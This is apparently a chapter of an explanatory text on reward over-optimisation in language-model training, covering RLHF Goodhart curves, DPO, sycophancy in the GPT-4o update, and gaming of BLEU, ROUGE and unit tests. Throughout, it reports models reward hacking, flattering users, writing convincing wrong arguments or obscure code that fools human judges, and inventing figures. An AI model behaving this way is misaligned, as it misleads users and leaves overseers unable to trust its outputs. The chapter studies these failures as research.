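Developers who can't predict where quality starts to decline can look for that point by experiment. They can train several copies of a model against the same reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and ask people which copies give better answers.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts. They then used reinforcement learning to train policies against it, with KL penalties ranging from weak to strong. People compared each policy's summaries with those that the posts' authors had written.

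Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose. This is strong Goodhart, measured with human judgments. One heavily optimised policy summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It summarised posts about a gymnastics hobby and an office password in much the same style.

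But the same method worked very well when used in moderation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the reference summaries, the figure was 43%. Stiennon and colleagues also tried selecting summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts words shared with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level, than with any of the reward models. A learned reward model may therefore still be the best proxy available, even though people can over-optimise it.

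A milder weakening of the reward model is harder to detect. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with individual judges on 71% of pairs of summaries written by a small model trained without reinforcement learning, but on only 62% of pairs written by a model trained with it. But the judges' agreement with one another also fell, from about 69% to 60%, so the trained model's summaries may just have been harder to tell apart.

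### A reward model in place of people

Measuring how true quality changes as optimisation increases takes many human judgments, which are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true goal. The researchers used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model.

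One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked ten answers, "A sponge" scored highest. When it ranked a hundred, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the tornado answer at 0.90 and the sponge answer at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48.

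Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues plot the scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural choice because the best of n normally distributed scores grows roughly as √(2 ln n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1. They tried various formulas and chose one for each method. In the table, α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the RLHF objective), and the gain is the increase in gold score from the start.

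| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance d at which the gain is back to zero | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Each formula peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, it is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting each distance into its formula gives the gain at the peak.

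Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at very small distances, because its slope is infinite at zero. Neither formula comes from a theory of why reward models fail.

Gao and colleagues give α and β only as graphs, so this example uses round numbers, α = 1 and β = 0.25. With these values, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, where the gain is one standard deviation of the gold score. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 150 answers. At n = 60,000 the gain has fallen to 0.66 standard deviations. It doesn't reach zero until n is about 24 million, so a developer using best-of-n probably couldn't afford enough samples to lose the whole gain.

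Reinforcement learning can go much further. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, and falls back to zero at a divergence of about 150. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d was roughly proportional to training time. Training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak would then cancel the whole gain.

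### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimisation. As they grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α hardly changed for reinforcement learning. The distance to the peak for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with α/β, so a small drop in β moves the peak much further out. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 doubles the KL divergence at the peak, from about 20 to 41, and raises the gain from 1.8 to 2.2.

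Training reward models on more comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less decline, though α and β didn't follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from better answers. The comparison covers only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

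How much KL divergence is too much depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Similarly, Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human judges rated summaries from the two methods about equally at the same average reward, even though reinforcement learning had moved the policy further.

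Gao and colleagues attribute α and β to different mechanisms. Ordinary noise in the proxy makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which lowers α. Noise that is normally distributed and independent of the goal would never make the gold score fall by itself. They think the fall, and so most of β, comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

If so, new comparisons should help. Suppose developers split a training run into k equal stages and, before each one, train a new reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers. If every stage follows the original curve from its start, the total gain becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). In the example, splitting the run in two would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 3.0. But Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages are very short.

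### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons of answers without fitting a separate reward model. In the exact solution to the usual RLHF objective, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. DPO therefore treats a constant times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward for an answer and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which answers people preferred.

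Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation occurs even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods. For each, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a policy near its reference. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human ones.

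As the constraint loosened, the win rate rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. They had not seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest models declined almost immediately, and the largest were the most robust, especially when trained with a method called IPO.

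Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results support a curve that rises and then falls but can't establish its exact form.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that comparisons don't fully determine the policy. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose one person prefers answer A to answer B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, whether the policy gives each of them 50% or gives each of them 1% and the other 98% to an answer that nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial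 probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that it grows as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller therefore limits the gain.

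Their theory treats alignment as a selection problem. There is a large pool of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant, and the policy has to choose one. It knows nothing about the rewards except what M comparisons between pairs of answers reveal. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward, they prove that

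gain ≤ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. The first bound comes from K. For any positive number t, a general inequality about KL divergence gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²/2

where t²/2 is the logarithm of the average of e^(tR) for a standard normal reward R. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K), which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives a gain of at most √(2K). This holds however many comparisons the developer has.

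The second bound comes from the number of comparisons, M. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. The policy can expect only the average reward from any other answer. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a typical prompt. The best of N standard normal rewards averages at most √(2 log N), so even a perfect ranking of the compared answers would give an expected reward of at most about √(2 log(2pM)).

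Aouad and colleagues show that the bounds are nearly the best possible by taking about √(2M) answers and comparing every pair once, which uses about M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws a random group of these answers, no larger than K allows, and picks the highest-ranked. Because log √M is half of log M, the method's gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit when M and K are large. Occasional wrong choices by the judges don't change the form of the result, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the mistakes average out.

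#### What doubling the gain would cost

When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, because log M must become four times as large. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

More optimisation doesn't get around this. The theory suggests increasing the KL divergence, K, in step with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling M therefore justifies only about 0.69 more KL divergence, which for best-of-n means doubling n. Stiennon and colleagues' final dataset had about 65,000 comparisons, so log M is 11, while the policy that wrote about the fridge had a KL divergence of 250. The figures aren't directly comparable, because much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward, but the difference is very large.

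But the theory doesn't explain why quality falls. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, so raising it can't lower the expected true reward. The gain levels off once the data is used up. Quality falls only if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way, as real reward models often are.

#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, much larger than the one Gao and colleagues used. The gold model compared answers written by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained proxy reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

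They then fitted a + b·f(M) to ten such peaks, with four choices of f. For proxies with 0.6 billion parameters, the share of the variation that each explained was:

| Form of f(M) | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √(log M) from log M much less clearly. Over the range tested, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is hard to distinguish from a straight line in log M. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the gold model's choices, log M fitted slightly better for this size of proxy. √(log M) fitted significantly better for proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained without noise.

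This affects how many comparisons a larger gain requires. If the gain grew with log M itself, doubling it would take M² comparisons, so the developer with 1,000 would need a million instead of the trillion given by the fourth-power rule. That rule also ignores the constant a in the fitted curves. It follows from the theory, and the experiment is too narrow to confirm it.

The experiment also tests only part of the formula. The largest n allowed a KL divergence of about 8, while log M rose from 6.4 to 12.6. If p were 1, K would have been the tighter limit for most of this range, but scores continued to rise with M. A small p could explain that, but Aouad and colleagues did not estimate p. They increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons on the same prompts. They got similar results when they reweighted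 the sampled answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning, but they did not train any policies.

### More accurate judges and worse policies

Developers can try to get more out of each comparison, instead of collecting more, by having the reward model reason before it decides. Some reward models now read two answers, write out their reasoning and then name the better one. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared such reasoning judges with judges that name the better answer immediately. The task was creative writing, and the judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

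The 32-billion-parameter gold model had learned from votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of the vote-based preferences in a test set. The researchers used it to label pairs of human-written stories, then trained the smaller judges on those labels. On new pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did at every size. The researchers then used both kinds of judge to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to compare.

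Here the ranking usually reversed. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained by the immediate judge reached a higher peak according to the gold model. Its average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two comparisons in three. The uncertainty range for this advantage excluded zero in five settings. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell an average of 130 points after their peaks, compared with 60 for those trained by immediate judges.

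Even among reasoning judges, a more accurate judge did not always train a better policy. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Rafailov and colleagues had found a similar pattern with DPO. Among policies of the same size, they saw no clear relationship between how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted people's choices and how good its answers were.

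This seems to conflict with Gui and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicted well where best-of-n would go wrong. But they measured accuracy on the reference policy's answers, and best-of-n chooses among those same answers. During training, the policy starts to write answers that the accuracy test didn't include. Raychev and colleagues measured their judges' accuracy on stories written by people, then used the judges to compare stories written by a changing model.

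In their comparison, the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning and the immediate ones by imitating labels. Because the judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, the comparison doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. Training against larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' results.

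The effect of policy size was less consistent. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a policy of the same size peaked at about step 320, but one twice as large peaked at about step 130. Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the larger one diverged less in the same number of steps. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the cause isn't clear from their results.

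### What a gold reward model can't show about people

Experiments with a gold model measure how far a fitted reward model departs from the judgments it learned from, but not how far people's judgments depart from the goal. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it.

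If the researchers who trained the booking assistant had used a gold model fitted to users' ratings, it would probably have rated false confirmations as highly as the users did. The proxy would have learned this from the gold model, the two scores would have risen together, and the curve would have shown no over-optimisation.

A gold model can also make mistakes that people would not. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the sponge. Heavily optimised policies also produce text unlike anything in the gold model's training data, so a falling gold score shows that the scores of two learned models have diverged, but not always which model is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a large reward model could be hacked with enough optimisation.

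Raychev and colleagues' results show that much can depend on the choice of gold model. Their gold model belonged to the same family as the judges and, like the winning judges, gave its verdicts without reasoning. In one setting where the immediate judge won, 94% of its policy's stories at the peak began with the same line, which a gold model that compares two stories at a time cannot detect. A different and much larger Qwen3 model compared a sample of stories and preferred those from the immediate judge's policies in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

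Stiennon and colleagues' experiment remains the best check on these curves because people made the final judgments. But it covered only one task, in which judges could check an answer by reading a short post. The researchers also trained the judges carefully, and the judges agreed with them on 77% of comparisons. Users rating a chatbot have no such training and often can't check what it tells them.

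## What gets worse when models are trained on human approval?

By the spring of 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, with an added reward based on users' ratings. The update passed the company's tests and early users seemed to like it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of releasing it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

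Offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. An A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. The company chose to go with the good results despite the testers' unease and launched the update.

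OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

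The ratings still seem to have predicted what users liked, since users in the A/B test liked the model, but a quality that no test scored got worse. The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward, because thumbs-up ratings were among the things it measured. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

It is less certain that the ratings caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a version that left out the new reward. (It did add sycophancy tests to its launch reviews.)

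### What models learn before anyone rates them

Some sycophancy is present before any training on approval. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only been pretrained, to finished releases. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added claim, such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities the models gave each option.

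When a user suggests a wrong answer, the model switches to it only if the suggestion outweighs the model's initial preference for the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and the suggested wrong one 10%. The right answer's lead, measured in log-odds, is log 8, or about 2.1, so a suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 will not change the model's answer. If the probabilities were 60% and 20%, the lead would be only 1.1, and the same suggestion would change the answer. Later training usually makes models more confident, so a finished chatbot may change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives users' suggestions just as much weight.

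Yao and colleagues found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected afterwards without giving a reason. Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model, including versions with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. To show that training on approval made a chatbot sycophantic, researchers therefore need to compare the same model before and after that training.

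### Wrong answers that convince the judges

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, fitted either to people's verdicts on similar arguments or to their general preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each one. The researchers chose this reward because people who checked programs in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

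Judges then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to check a program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it had a large effect on the judges:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
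|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by arguing for one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read. In one example, both versions wrote a faulty program. The trained version's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier version's, but it passed every test the judges thought to write.

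#### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for the question-answering task. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the passage at all, so it couldn't have recognised a correct answer. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original setup, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

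Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it didn't fall.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long inputs. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to represent people who don't have time to check a long article.

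People often have to rate answers they can't check, as with the failed booking. But most developers would try to give the model enough information to answer the question, so the original percentages are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. In the original experiment, the model could improve its score almost only by sounding right, while in the corrected one it could also do so by being right, so approval and accuracy could improve together.

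The critics did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. They also didn't rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result, so that result is the stronger of the two findings.

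### Simulated customers, voters and followers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied models that compete for an audience. They had small Qwen and Llama models write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. An audience of 20 fictional characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between two messages about the same subject. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

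With this audience, the trained models usually beat the originals, with win rates up to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages with each kind before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns give the relative change, averaged over both models and both methods, first for the main audience and then for a second one described only by traits such as age and income.

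| Content | Qwen | Llama | Change, main audience | Change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 | +29% | +18% |
| Populist language | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 | +10% | +19% |
| Invented figures, elections | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | +25% | 0% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 | +22% | −6% |
| Invented figures, social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 | +71% | +9% |

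The best-known result from this work is a 189% increase in disinformation on social media, which was Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's rate fell by 29% in the same test. "Disinformation" here means any figure that the source didn't contain. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Misleading sales claims and populist language increased on average with both audiences, but the other results depended on the audience.

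Deception also seems unlikely to have won the additional sales. With the main audience, Llama's pitches gained 5.9 points over an even split, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, that would explain only a small part of the gain. Qwen gained half a point at most with the same audience, yet its misleading claims also increased. With the second audience, Qwen gained up to 7.8 points, while misleading claims became more common by only about 0.1 points. In these experiments, most of the deception looks like a by-product of a change in style.

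People also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the preference was not unique to GPT-4o-mini. But El and Zou did not include a model trained on randomly picked messages, so their results can't separate the effect of the audience's choices from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They also suggest that real audiences might punish false claims that a simulated one would miss.

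### Training for warmth without a reward

If a friendly style brings false claims with it, training a model on the style alone should make it less accurate, even if nobody rates its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer without changing the content. They then trained the models on these replies with supervised fine-tuning, using no reward model and no selection for approval.

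The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average was 7.4. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When users also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. A model might sympathise with a user who was feeling down and then agree that the Earth is flat.

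Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on the cause:

- Most warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. The exception was the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
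- The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'.

The cold models are the most important control because they make it unlikely that fine-tuning on these conversations would reduce accuracy regardless of style. According to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o also rewrote both sets of answers, making the cold set by removing warmth from the warm one. But cold answers are also more concise and direct, so the comparison can't separate the effect of warmth from the effects of these other differences.

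#### A neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a better control is to train on the original answers, with no change of tone. They did this with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three open models, and the neutral versions often got worse as well. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

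| Model | Misconceptions: original, neutral, warm | General knowledge: original, neutral, warm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 74, 65, 65 | 66, 64, 60 |
| Qwen | 82, 73, 76 | 54, 49, 45 |
| DeepSeek | 73, 70, 71 | 49, 35, 44 |

The warm versions did no worse than the neutral ones on misconceptions. On general knowledge, the warm versions of two models did worse than the neutral ones, and the warm version of the third did much better. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is training on conversations that differ from the tests. When they fine-tuned on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, scores on misconceptions barely changed, even when the answers were uniformly warm.

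However, that warm training lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. For every model, a version whose tone varied with the task scored higher than the warm version. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test had little room to show an increase, because the original Llama already agreed with users more than 96% of the time.

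The two controls gave different results, perhaps because the experiments differed in several ways. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were much larger than the Llama and Qwen models that Shi and colleagues trained, and small models may lose more in fine-tuning. The cold answers had also been rewritten, which may have improved them, while the neutral ones had not. Training the same large models on warm, neutral and cold answers would be a better test. For now, the evidence that warmth makes models agree with false beliefs is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at answering plain factual questions.

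Reducing sycophancy can also make models colder. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations. By default they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A system prompt that put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven became more likely to withhold appropriate support. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have seen the improvement and missed the harm.

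### Answer length

The problems so far mostly involve rewards that omit something valuable. Rewards can also include something with no value in itself, and the standard example is answer length.

Longer answers are often more complete, so people comparing answers have good reason to prefer them on average. They may also mistake length for thoroughness. Either way, a reward model can learn to give points for length itself. Suppose it adds 0.4 points for every 100 words. If two answers contain the same information but one is 250 words longer, the longer one scores one point higher, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time.

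During training, the policy can gain that point by giving a better answer or by adding 250 words. Adding words is usually easier, because it works for almost any question and requires no new knowledge, so length stops being a sign of completeness. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on a reward from users' upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality.

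Because length is easy to count, developers can estimate how much of a rise in reward comes from longer answers. If training raises the average reward by 1.5 points and adds 300 words to the average answer, and the reward model gives 1.2 points for that added length, only 0.3 points are left for everything else. The extra words aren't necessarily useless, since some may contain information the question called for. To find out, people would have to compare answers of similar length or judge whether shortening the longer ones removes anything useful.

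### How goblins spread

A reward for something irrelevant can also affect answers that it never scored. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that was unusually easy to trace. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The models were using the creatures in metaphors, and later versions did so more often, until the company looked for the cause.

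At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which made goblins nearly 80 times as common in its responses as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for its style, and the reward unintentionally favored mentions of creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words.

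The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but during training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same network produces both kinds of answer, so an update made for one can change the other. Suppose a word appears in one in 1,000 nerdy answers and one in 50,000 ordinary ones. If training adds 1.1 to the word's log-odds in both settings, it becomes about three times as common in both. This simple model of what may have happened fits the pattern the company saw. In the ordinary setting, the KL divergence from such a change would be about 0.00003, so a KL penalty would hardly discourage it.

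The habit could also spread from one model to the next. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those examples can include goblins without the nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

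OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed its reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit of using those words. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good but indirect, because OpenAI did not report training an otherwise identical model without it.

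Mentions of goblins did little harm and are easy to count. A tendency to agree too readily could spread in the same two ways, but no single word would reveal it. To detect it, developers would need to test the model on kinds of conversation that the reward never covered.

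## What gets worse when models are trained to pass automatic checks?

Flattery doesn't affect a program that scores answers, but a fixed scoring rule has other problems. Developers trained language models to score well on such programs before RLHF became common, and two early results show these problems.

BLEU scores a machine translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Google's researchers trained models to imitate human translations, then used reinforcement learning to raise BLEU. For English to French, BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6, and the average score went from 4.46 to 4.44.

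Before the reinforcement learning step, BLEU had been a useful guide. An older translation system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a rating of 3.87, and the new models had improved on that rating by about 0.18 points for each additional point of BLEU. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 to the rating. The researchers acknowledged that the raters could have missed a real improvement because the sample of sentences and the change in BLEU were both small. But they left reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's own production data.

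Paulus and colleagues found a clear decline in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017). They trained models to summarise news articles by imitation, by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, or by both together. People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
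| ROUGE reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

ROUGE counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, whether or not they form sentences. One high-scoring summary of a motor race ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." Adding the imitation loss back to training erased more than half of the gain in ROUGE but produced the summaries that people liked best.

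### How unit tests become a reward

Unit tests seem a much better proxy than word overlap because they run the code. A test might give a sorting function the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. During training, the model writes several programs for the same task. A program that passes all the tests gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.

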